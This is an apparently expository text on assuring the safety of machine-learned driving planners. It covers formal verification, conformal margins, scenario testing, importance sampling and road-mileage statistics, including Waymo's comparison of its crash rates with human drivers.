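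Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. ACT, which gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. But the benchmark's designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so a verifier that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200.

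Rounding causes a subtler problem, because verifiers often assume exact arithmetic while computers round. The published counts for an adaptive cruise control benchmark imply that at least one question received both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised neither answer, since their rules allow this when a counterexample works only within a tolerance of 0.0001. A developer should therefore leave a margin in the requirement, verify the network at the precision the vehicle uses, and run a second verifier. It would be better still if tools output proofs that a separate program could check, as Ladner and colleagues eventually want.

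### Computing every state the vehicle can reach

A network that satisfies its requirement in each cycle can still steer a vehicle into a collision, because each output changes the next input. Closed-loop verification therefore combines the network with equations for the vehicle's motion. It starts from a set of states, such as every position within 10 cm of the planned path, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for each cycle. If none of the sets overlaps an obstacle, the vehicle cannot hit one as long as the equations hold. The same kind of argument, applied to a simpler controller, justifies the recoverable region in a Simplex design.

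The computed sets are larger than the true ones, and the excess tends to grow. Suppose a controller removes half of the taxi's sideways error in each cycle. An error of 10 cm shrinks to about 0.1 mm after ten cycles. A crude calculation adds a correction between −5 and 5 cm to an error between −10 and 10 cm and gets a range of −15 to 15 cm, because it ignores the fact that the correction always opposes the error. The range grows by half in every cycle and reaches 5.8 metres on each side after ten. The calculation then shows a possible collision with the van, although the taxi is almost exactly on its path.

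Analysing many cycles together preserves more of the connection between error and correction but takes more computing. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces also helps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) finds that on its benchmarks most of the excess comes from the equations of motion, not the network. In one test with a 500-neuron controller, only seven neurons were uncertain in the first pass. But those controllers are small relative to the difficulty of the motion, and a street adds people whose motion nobody can reduce to equations. The developer has to assume limits on what those people might do, and looser limits make the sets grow even faster.

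### Certifying the controller instead of the planner

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, avoid verifying the planner, which generates trajectories with networks that often have millions of parameters. A separate tracking controller with at most about 100 neurons compares the vehicle's state with the next few points of the trajectory and corrects the difference.

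Before deployment, the method samples a trajectory from the planner, holds it fixed, and computes every state the vehicle could reach while the small controller follows it. The calculation covers a set of starting states and all disturbances up to a stated size. If the vehicle always avoids the obstacles and ends at the goal, the trajectory goes into a library. In operation, the planner proposes a new trajectory, and the vehicle follows the most similar one in the library.

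Nath and colleagues applied this to diffusion models, flow-matching models (which gradually transform random noise into a trajectory), neural differential equations and a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The vehicles were simulated ground robots and quadcopters, plus one real wheeled robot. On a simplified quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane, 78.5% of 126 diffusion plans were safe without feedback, and 94.4% were safe when the controller followed them. For the vision-language model on a ground robot, only 16% of 50 trials were safe even with the controller. All the library trajectories are certified safe in both cases, but this is partly because the method discards any plan it cannot certify.

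In one experiment, a million random simulations of a quadcopter following one trajectory produced seven collisions, which a smaller test could easily have missed. Verification would have rejected the trajectory without any simulations, because the reachable set overlapped the obstacle.

Certifying a five-second flight of a full three-dimensional quadcopter took about 36 minutes, but Motional's planner must produce a new plan every tenth of a second. A taxi would therefore have to compute its library in advance and check the stored sets against the obstacles on each street. In a test with the simplified quadcopter, the check took about 0.12 seconds.

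The obstacles in these experiments stood still, and the method was given their positions. The certificate depends on the motion model and the disturbance limits, and it covers only the starting states in the calculation. It also doesn't show that the planner chose a sensible speed past the parked van, because the list of obstacles leaves out undetected pedestrians.

### Conformal prediction

Statistical methods can handle networks of any size because they examine only the results. Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a safety margin. Suppose the developer records *n* pedestrians and notes, for each one, the largest distance *s* between predicted and actual position over the next few seconds. To limit the failure rate to *α*, the developer sorts the *n* errors and takes the *k*-th smallest as the margin *q*:

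*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

P(*s* for the next pedestrian ≤ *q*) ≥ 1 − *α*

With 19 pedestrians and a failure rate of 10%, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the planner stays at least 0.8 metres from each predicted position. The formula works because the next pedestrian's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and 18 of those places are within the margin. It holds even if the prediction network is inaccurate, although the margin is then large.

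The 90% is an average in two senses. First, it averages over possible calibration sets. With only 19 recorded pedestrians, about one calibration set in 12 produces a margin that covers fewer than 80% of future pedestrians. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a version of the guarantee that accounts for this variation. With 1,000 recorded pedestrians, it gives 99% confidence that the margin covers at least about 88% of future pedestrians.

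The guarantee also averages over kinds of pedestrian. If one pedestrian in 20 is a running child and the margin covers 93% of everyone else, it can cover only a third of the running children and still reach 90% overall. The developer can calibrate separately for running children if the vehicle can recognise them and the record contains enough of them.

Conformal prediction is impractical for guaranteeing very small failure rates. The formula gives no finite margin unless *n* + 1 is at least 1/*α*, so directly guaranteeing a failure rate of one in 20 million would take about 20 million recorded passes. It is more useful for conditional claims, such as how closely pedestrians follow their predicted paths once they have stepped out.

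### When the planner changes the traffic

The ranking argument requires the old and new pedestrians to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. A new planner can break this condition by changing how pedestrians behave, as in defeater D2 of the parked-van argument. The margin affects how the vehicle drives, which affects how pedestrians behave, and their behavior determines what the margin should have been.

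*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a prediction program that did not account for this reaction. A margin of about 0.54 metres, calibrated once, should have covered 90% of the pedestrian's paths but covered almost none. Recalibrating after every change of plan also failed in the early rounds, because each new margin was calculated from data on the previous plan.

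Their repair adds an allowance for the pedestrian's reaction to the next change:

new margin = margin from the latest data + *κ* × change in margin

The constant *κ* limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift in response to a change in the margin. Suppose the old margin is 2 metres, the latest data suggest 0.8 metres and *κ* is 0.5. The new margin is 1.2 metres, because 0.8 + 0.5 × (2 − 1.2) = 1.2. In the simulation, the margin settled at about 0.78 metres and kept its 90% coverage throughout. The guarantee holds only if the starting margin is safe and the limit on how strongly people react is correct. The simulator's equations determine that limit, but for a real street the developer would have to estimate it from observations.

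Binny and Dixit let the traffic and the margin adjust to each other over several rounds. In a simulation with three vehicles, a margin calibrated once missed the true position in 40.4% of predictions, against a target of 10%. After four rounds of recalibrating the margin and retraining the predictor, the miss rate was 7.1%, and the share of successful trips had risen from 88.5% to 97%. With two vehicles, the margin calibrated once was far larger than necessary, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. The process is guaranteed to settle only if each round changes the traffic less than the one before. Without retraining, the margins in the three-vehicle test began to change again in later rounds.

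Both methods improve on the adaptive filter described earlier, which controls only the long-run average error rate. But they need data from each new version of the planner. For a taxi, the early rounds should take place in simulation or with a safety driver, because the first margins may be wrong.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

The vehicle should detect when deployment conditions differ from those used for calibration. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs score each scene, and researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

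*Forecasting the Past* (2026) describes a detector that measures how much a prediction network would have to change to fit the motion it has just observed. The detector reached 95.8% at identifying planning failures in one simulated driving scenario, but only 70.9% at detecting changed conditions in the Shifts dataset. A developer who quoted only the first figure would give a misleading impression of the detector's performance.

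A safety case should also compare any elaborate monitor with a simple one, because a high score can have a simple explanation. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined monitors that try to predict when a planner will depart from a human expert's driving. The novelty of the camera image had almost no predictive value. A monitor trained on the planner's internal signals did well, but a simpler one that used only the car's motion, the planned trajectory and the driving command did better. For heading errors, the command alone reached an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors mostly happen in turns.

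Detection speed also matters. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats detection as a search for the moment when a stream of errors changes, because the error in each frame may be small while the errors add up. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a detector of this kind needed 8.2 time steps to raise an alarm when given the form of the change in advance and 12.4 when it was not. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a taxi at 12 m/s travels about 15 metres before the slower alarm, which is further than its stopping distance allows beside the van.

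Alarms for unfamiliar scenes are hard to use because such scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Only about one alarm in 56 is correct, so the response has to be mild, such as slowing down. The detector will also raise no alarm for a pedestrian behind a parked van on a street that looks familiar.

Other methods estimate confidence from driving conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* feeds current measurements of light, weather and speed into a probabilistic network, which estimates how likely the object detector is to be working correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. The method also learns the limits of the ODD from simulated drives. An engineer needs to review its example output because, if "fog" means visibility in metres, as the accompanying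 table defines it, one pair of rules permits fast driving in heavy rain when visibility is poor and forbids it when visibility is good.

### Claims for the safety case

The table words a claim for each kind of result, with invented figures for the taxi.

| Result | Claim it supports | Assumption to argue separately |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output proof | For every van distance from 15 to 40 metres and taxi speed from 8 to 12 m/s, with the other inputs in stated ranges, the value network scores the slow pass above the fast one | The inputs describe the scene correctly, the ranges cover the ODD, and the verifier is sound for the network as installed |
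| Closed-loop proof | From any state in the stated starting set, the controller keeps the taxi clear of all listed obstacles for five seconds | The motion model and disturbance limits hold, and the obstacle list is complete |
| Conformal margin | With this planner, the next pedestrian stays within 0.8 metres of the prediction with an average probability of at least 90% | Calibration and deployment are exchangeable, and the average hides no badly covered group |
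| Conformal margin adjusted for reactions | After the planned update, there is 95% confidence that at least 90% of pedestrians will stay within 1.2 metres | The limit on people's reactions is correct, and the first margin was safe |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | On the stated test set, the detector flags 90% of unfamiliar scenes and 5% of familiar ones | Real changes resemble the test set, and the alarm leaves time for a safe response |
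| Runtime confidence estimate | In tests where the estimate was about 95%, the object detector was right about 95% of the time | The relationship still holds in current conditions, and the condition sensors work |

Retraining affects these claims differently. If the taxi's value network gets new weights, the developer has to run the verifier again. If driving behaviour changes, the developer has to recompute the conformal margins, and a detector that uses the planner's internal signals needs new tests. The closed-loop certificates remain valid when only the generative planner changes, because they cover the small controller and a fixed set of trajectories. But the new planner may propose trajectories unlike any in that set, and the taxi would then follow a certified trajectory that is a poor substitute for the proposed one.

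## Scenario-based testing of a learned planner

The parked-van argument assumes that the taxi hits 4% of the pedestrians who step out when it passes slowly, and 40% when it passes fast. The developer has to estimate these rates by running the whole planner past many vans, mostly in simulation, and counting the collisions, because a proof about a single network cannot establish them. Each run needs a scenario, a described sequence of traffic events with parameters such as speeds and distances.

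### From a parked van to one test

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence in ordinary language, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van as the taxi approaches". A logical scenario names the parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes a value for every parameter, so engineers can repeat the test. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) traces these levels to the German PEGASUS project.

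The table turns the functional scenario above into a logical one and then into a single test, with invented figures.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi's speed 60 metres before the van | 8 to 14 m/s | 12 m/s |
| Taxi's distance when the pedestrian appears | 5 to 30 m | 10 m |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0.5 to 4 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Space between the van and the taxi's path | 0.5 to 2 m | 1.5 m |
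| Height of the van | 1.9 to 3 m | 2.6 m |
| Hardest braking the road allows | 3 to 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

The tester sets the taxi's speed only at the start, because the planner controls it from then on. If the planner slows the taxi to 8 m/s before the pedestrian appears, the taxi stops 0.7 metres short of the pedestrian, assuming the same half-second delay as in the first example. If the taxi is still travelling at 12 m/s at that point, it hits the pedestrian at 9.8 m/s (35 km/h).

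Ten values for each of the six parameters give a million concrete tests. Four more parameters, such as lighting and the distance to the car behind, would raise that to 10 billion. ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, suggests segmentation, in which the developer divides the possibilities into groups and tests representatives of each. When a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, for example, Kusano and colleagues expect the same outcome whether the road has two lanes or five, so they don't test every road width.

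ISO 34502 also describes two kinds of test objective. A developer can set a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour, or require the vehicle to prevent every accident that a model of a competent and careful driver would prevent. Comparing the vehicle with a driver model exposes scenarios that the vehicle handles poorly and that an average rate would hide, but doesn't show how often those scenarios occur.

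Tests are most informative when they are neither trivial nor impossible. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public driving dataset and calculated how hard the tested vehicle would have to brake for each combination of distance and relative speed. They left out the easiest cases and those beyond anything human drivers had managed, and sampled most densely where the vehicle would have to brake harder than human drivers did in 99% of the recorded cut-ins.

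### Where scenarios come from

Waymo's engineers first use expert analysis to list possible conflicts. They combine types of road user, starting and ending positions, manoeuvres and traffic signals, and discard combinations that cannot produce a conflict. They then check the list against crash records. Police reports contain little information about the seconds before a crash, so the company also uses video from studies of ordinary driving.

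Developers can use driving logs to learn how conditions differ in a new city. Before launching in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo found eight to nine times as many pedestrians there as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, and 34% more street parking. Its scenario library already contained pedestrians emerging from behind parked vehicles, but few double-parked vehicles. Waymo added scenarios such as a person jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

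Companies can also pool scenarios. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) describes Safety Pool, a British database with 250,000 scenarios. Contributors earn credits according to how unusual and valid their scenarios are, and spend them on access to other contributors' scenarios. Without the credits, companies would have little reason to share data with competitors.

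Learned models can generate scenarios too. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes generative models that learn ordinary traffic and then steer it towards dangerous situations, and language models that write collision trajectories directly. It stresses realism, which matters because a generator with collisions as its only goal could place a pedestrian two metres in front of the taxi, which would reveal nothing about the planner.

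*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) reports how many of its generated collisions were avoidable. When the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot drove, the share was about 40% in one set-up and 80% in another. Because the total number of collisions includes unavoidable ones, quoting only that number could make a planner look much worse than it is, or a generator look much better.

### How many simulations a crash rate needs

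A developer can estimate the probability *r* of a crash in a simulated drive by running *n* random drives and counting the crashes. When *r* is small, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of *r*, is about 1/√(*nr*), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/*r* drives. That is 100 million drives for a crash probability of one in a million, and 2 billion for the taxi's criterion of one collision in 20 million passes.

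The drives must also reflect how often each situation occurs on real roads. *TeraSim* (2025) points out that a list of predefined scenarios does not reflect these frequencies, so the share of scenarios that end in a crash can't be used as the planner's crash rate in real traffic.

Importance sampling reduces the number of drives by making dangerous traffic common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. The developer draws each drive *x* from a proposal distribution *q* instead of the real distribution *p*, and calculates:

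estimate of *r* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) · *w*(*xᵢ*), where *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

*I*(*x*) is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight *w* is small for drives that the proposal has made more common. *Transfer Importance Sampling* (2022) explains that the estimate is right on average if *q* gives some probability to every drive that could really happen and end in a crash.

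In the van example, a pedestrian steps out once in a million passes, and the taxi may hit at most 5% of those pedestrians. If a pedestrian steps out in every simulated pass, each collision gets a weight of one in a million. The developer then needs about 1,900 passes instead of 2 billion.

### How a poor proposal misleads

Choosing *q* was easy there because the danger was obvious. The ideal *q* would give the exact crash probability from one drive, but constructing it requires already knowing that probability.

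Suppose running children are 5% of the people who step out but account for half of the collisions, and only one in 10,000 pedestrians drawn from the proposal is a running child. The estimate is still right on average, but about nine in ten sets of 1,900 passes will contain no collision with a running child. In those sets, the estimated collision rate among people who step out will be about 2.5% instead of the true 5%, with an apparent standard error of only 14% of the estimate. In most of the remaining sets, a single collision with a running child, which has a weight of 500, will push the estimate to nearly 29%.

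Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that the estimated risk can be too low whenever the proposal distribution neglects one of several ways to fail. The usual error calculation does not reveal the underestimate. They instead learn a region that is deliberately larger than the set of failures, which gives an upper limit on the risk rather than a precise estimate. The proof that this region contains every failure relies on a geometric assumption about where failures lie, which the developer of a learned planner would have to justify.

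Long drives add another difficulty, because the weight of a drive is the product of the weights at each time step. If the proposal changes the probability of what happens by a factor of 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight can reach almost 14,000. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) warns that such differences can stall the search for a better proposal.

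### Training traffic to test the planner

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, kept the importance-sampling weights under control by rarely interfering with the simulated traffic. The simulated cars drive normally until a neural network decides that one of them should do something dangerous, such as cut in. The network learned only from moments when a crash was possible, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps.

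On a simulated two-lane motorway, the method estimated the crash rate with about 91,000 tests, while ordinary simulation needed 190 million for the same precision. The team also drove a real car on test tracks among virtual traffic. There, the method reached that precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on another, instead of more than 20 million on each. These counts exclude the simulation needed to train the network.

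Feng and colleagues checked the motorway result against 234 million ordinary simulated drives, and the weighted crash rates agreed within the precision of the estimates. They also found that the tests underestimated the crash rate when the network collected its training data with the same policy it was trying to improve.

Some of the same researchers have since turned the method into an outside assessment of a complete driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines predefined scenarios with whole trips through randomised traffic. The scenarios test how a vehicle reacts to danger, and the trips also test whether it gets into danger unnecessarily, for example by staying in another driver's blind spot.

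Researchers used both the scenarios and the trips to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed 6 of 14 groups of scenarios. It avoided every pedestrian at a crosswalk but collided in 79% of the tests in which someone crossed elsewhere. On the trips, it crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The trips also exposed a fault that left the vehicle stuck in a roundabout after another car edged towards it from a particular position. The developers fixed this fault.

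This is good evidence that the method finds faults, but weaker evidence that it can confirm a good planner's safety, because at that crash rate ordinary simulation would also have produced about 100 crashes in 33,000 miles. Feng and colleagues' check is more relevant to a safe vehicle, since their simulated car crashed only about once in 6 million 400-metre tests. But their traffic consisted of other vehicles, so the check doesn't cover the person behind the van.

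Adversarial search ignores the scenario weights and looks for crashes. It helps find faults to fix, but it can't show how often they would occur. Kusano and colleagues add that if the search chooses new scenarios for each software release, the developer can't compare one release with the next.

### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

All of these simulations are closed-loop, meaning the planner's choices move the vehicle and affect what happens next. Many published results come from open-loop tests, in which the planner receives a recorded scene and outputs one trajectory. A program then grades that trajectory, traditionally by its distance from the human driver's path. Open-loop testing is fast and repeatable, but grading by distance penalizes good trajectories that differ from the driver's, as the early trajectory scorers did.

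*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for planners tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The closed-loop scores come from Bench2Drive, a benchmark with 220 short simulated routes. Among seven planners, UniAD stayed closest to the human path, with an average error of 0.73 metres, but had the second-worst driving score, 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the best driving score, 65.9. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, although its table yields about −0.14. With only seven planners, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

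Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a simple network matched the best open-loop results on a widely used dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration. With no information about the road, such a network would drive straight into a stopped van.

NAVSIM's score, which combines grades for collisions, progress and other criteria, does better. Its rank correlation with closed-loop driving scores across eight planners was 0.90. But the correlation for the collision grade alone was only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. SafeDrive had the best collision grade but came fifth of the eight in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but the scoring protocol they used for this comparison counts slow driving separately, so the cause is uncertain.

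The closed-loop score is a poor measure of safety. Under one common protocol, hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.5, and each penalty for slow driving multiplies it by 0.7. Two slow-driving penalties therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends reporting at least one benchmark built on real recordings and one with traffic that reacts to the vehicle. A safety case should also report collisions separately from progress.

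### Waymo's attentive reference driver

Waymo's collision avoidance tests are closed-loop and cover situations in which another road user does something surprising. NIEON, the company's model of an attentive driver, assumes a level of attention that nobody maintains all the time. Its response time comes from data on human drivers who were watching the road, and is shorter when the surprise develops faster. Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best result, whereas a human driver would have to choose one. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, putting the model in place of the driver responding to someone else's mistake prevented 84% of the serious injury risk.

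Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and central Phoenix, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. It divided the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, Waymo's system had to do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries, with a stricter injury threshold for children. The system met these criteria, but Kusano and colleagues give no collision counts, so outsiders can't tell by how much. The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the result doesn't measure the overall crash rate.

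The comparison may also fail to test whether the taxi slows down for the van before it can see anyone, which is the main question in this scenario. If the reference driver starts from the taxi's speed when the pedestrian appears, both may be travelling at 12 m/s and hit the pedestrian. The taxi would then match the benchmark even though it should have slowed earlier. The developer would need a separate requirement on approach speed, or a reference driver who chooses their own speed when approaching the van.

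One of Waymo's results shows that scenario-based testing still requires considerable judgement. A new release braked harder and earlier for crossing pedestrians, where the previous one had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more collisions in simulation, but its behaviour also changed the point at which the reference driver began to react, so its results relative to that driver barely changed. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the release still met the criteria. That may be right, but an assessor should ask why the more cautious behaviour led to more collisions.

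Waymo staff also helped create the benchmark and co-wrote *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which proposes a newer model of human drivers. An assessor could repeat the tests with a driver model developed outside Waymo. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) lists several, including a Japanese one that appears in United Nations rules.

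### Whether the simulator is credible

Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a test track, with the same software and soft dummies for pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track. In most tests, the simulated car must also be level with the real one or ahead of it at each moment, which means it brakes no earlier. These checks sensibly favour pessimistic errors. But 70 tests are a small sample of the 13,000 scenarios, and they leave out most conflicts with other vehicles because hitting a real car isn't safe. A simulator could also pass while being too optimistic in a minority of tests.

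Waymo ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision score for a group rarely changed by more than 1.5%. This shows that the simulator is consistent but not that it is accurate, because a simulator that always made pedestrians too easy to see would be just as consistent.

Simulated road users are harder to validate than simulated brakes. If the simulated taxi slows where the recorded one didn't, the driver behind can't keep following the recording. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that Waymo replaces the recording in such cases with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, calibrated on real crashes and near misses. Waymo considers this feasible for the few seconds after the simulation departs from the recording, and much harder over longer periods.

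Liu and colleagues compared overall crash statistics instead. Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan crash data, and the mix of crash types was also similar. They had no real data to check traffic density, speeds or waiting times against. Even a perfect match would only show that the simulated drivers behave realistically around each other. It wouldn't show whether pedestrians step out more often in front of a slow taxi, which is defeater D2.

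Simulators that generate video with neural networks, known as world models, may depict collisions poorly because their training data contain few crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) sets out a test with 100 source videos. People who don't know which model made a clip decide whether it shows a collision. If it doesn't, they record what averted the collision half a second beforehand: the other road user swerved, the tested car left its prescribed path, the scene froze, or the other road user vanished. If pedestrians vanish just before impact, an unsafe planner could complete its simulated tests without a recorded collision.

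### Arguing coverage when scenarios are missing

Nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios that ISO 21448 asks developers to look for, so the evidence for coverage has to be indirect. Liu and colleagues compared their 14 groups with local crash records and found that the groups matched the crash types in 63.3% of reports. Even these matches are loose, since "crash with a pedestrian" covers both an adult in plain view and a child behind a van.

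Counting the events that a scenario library fails to cover gives better evidence of its completeness. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions from situations in which a test driver had taken over, and its library had no suitable scenario for 106 of them, or 25%. Many of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. The company added the missing scenarios. If it then reviewed 300 new events and found every one covered, it could be 95% confident that the library missed fewer than 1% of such events. That claim would be useful only for the kinds of conflict that test drivers encounter, and only if "covered" were strictly defined. For a learned planner, the definition should include the approach speed.

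A small number of passes is also weak evidence within a scenario. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Michigan study, also reported that Autoware.Universe passed 6 of 14 scenarios, but not the same six. Four verdicts differ between the versions, and the number of test cases changed in three of those four scenarios. In the 2025 version, the system passed all 53 cases of turning left across traffic. The 2026 version has 91 cases of this scenario, and 2.6% of the runs ended in a collision. The two results are consistent because 53 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

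### Overfitting to the test

The International Transport Forum warned that manufacturers might optimise their vehicles for known test scenarios and leave them less safe elsewhere. With a learned planner, this can happen unintentionally. If every van in the test library is white, training towards a better test score may teach the planner to slow down for white vans. Waymo's practice carries some of this risk because its developers can evaluate individual software changes with the same collision avoidance tests that are later used to help decide on a release.

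The Forum recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising their scenarios, and that testing include extensive driving on public roads. Liu and colleagues randomise the traffic on every lap partly to make their test harder to game. Randomisation prevents a planner from memorising particular events, but the planner can still exploit anything the random events share, such as simulated pedestrians who always walk in a straight line.

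Hidden tests have a different weakness, which is that a developer learns a little about them from each result. Suppose an unsafe planner has a 5% chance of passing a hidden test by luck. If its developer submits 20 versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An assessor can reduce this problem by limiting the number of attempts, recording the failures and replacing the scenarios after each attempt.

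A developer needs a fixed set of scenarios to compare releases. It can keep that set for development and have a separate team prepare new scenarios for the safety case, as AMLAS requires for verification data. The new scenarios should include vans, streets and pedestrian behaviour that the developers have not seen, and ideally run in a second simulator. Once the developers have used the results to change the planner, these scenarios become part of the development set, and the next release needs new ones.

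## Road mileage, monitoring in service and retraining

Driving on public roads exposes a fleet to real pedestrians, who may react to a slow taxi differently from simulated ones, and to vans and streets that no engineer thought to simulate. But serious crashes are rare, so even a large fleet needs a long time to collect enough data to estimate how often it has them, and the developer will usually change the software before then.

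### How much crash-free driving proves

Suppose a fleet has crashes of some kind at a constant rate of *r* per mile, each independent of the others. The probability that it drives *m* miles without one is exp(−*rm*). After *m* miles with no such crash, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this probability less than 5%. The limit is:

exp(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *m* = 2.996/*r*, or about 3/*r*

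Under the statistical rule of three, if a fleet drives n miles without a death, its true death rate is below about 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the American research institute RAND applied this rule to road deaths. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with that confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million automated miles.

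The U.S. Department of Transportation estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, 2026). This lowers the requirement slightly, to 272 million miles without a death. One death would raise it to about 431 million miles, and two to about 572 million. A fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail the test at the first attempt, because it has only a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which a fleet as safe as human drivers would reach after 8.7 billion miles.

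For the parked van, the criterion of one collision in 20 million passes requires 60 million passes without a collision. If a taxi passes two parked vans per mile, that is 30 million miles. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week and could cover the distance in under eight weeks. A company with 20 taxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would need 27 years.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

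By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets, so it leaves out freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the districts where its taxis drive most.

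The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but both drivers were in it. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a fleet's record with crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

The table gives the main results. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate. The serious-injury, airbag and all-injury counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo reports.

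| Crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury in a rear-end crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36 to 58% |

Reductions this large cannot be due to chance. The reduction in rear-end crashes is smaller, which matters because a taxi that brakes for no visible reason can cause the driver behind to hit it. These counts do not record which vehicle hit the other.

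Waymo's staff produced the comparison and wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind its method. Outsiders can check much of it, since the company publishes its mileage and the identifiers of the crash reports it must file with the federal government. Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. That study isn't fully independent either, because the reinsurer Swiss Re worked on it with Waymo.

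Critics can object that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from current driving, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Claims were still 86% and 90% lower when the comparison was limited to drivers of the newest vehicles, which answers the objection about old cars. A regulator who requires vehicles to drive as well as a "competent and careful" driver would still want a stricter benchmark.

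Another objection is that a taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the taxi, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. This reply is convincing, especially because the pedestrian figures hardly depend on who is in the taxi.

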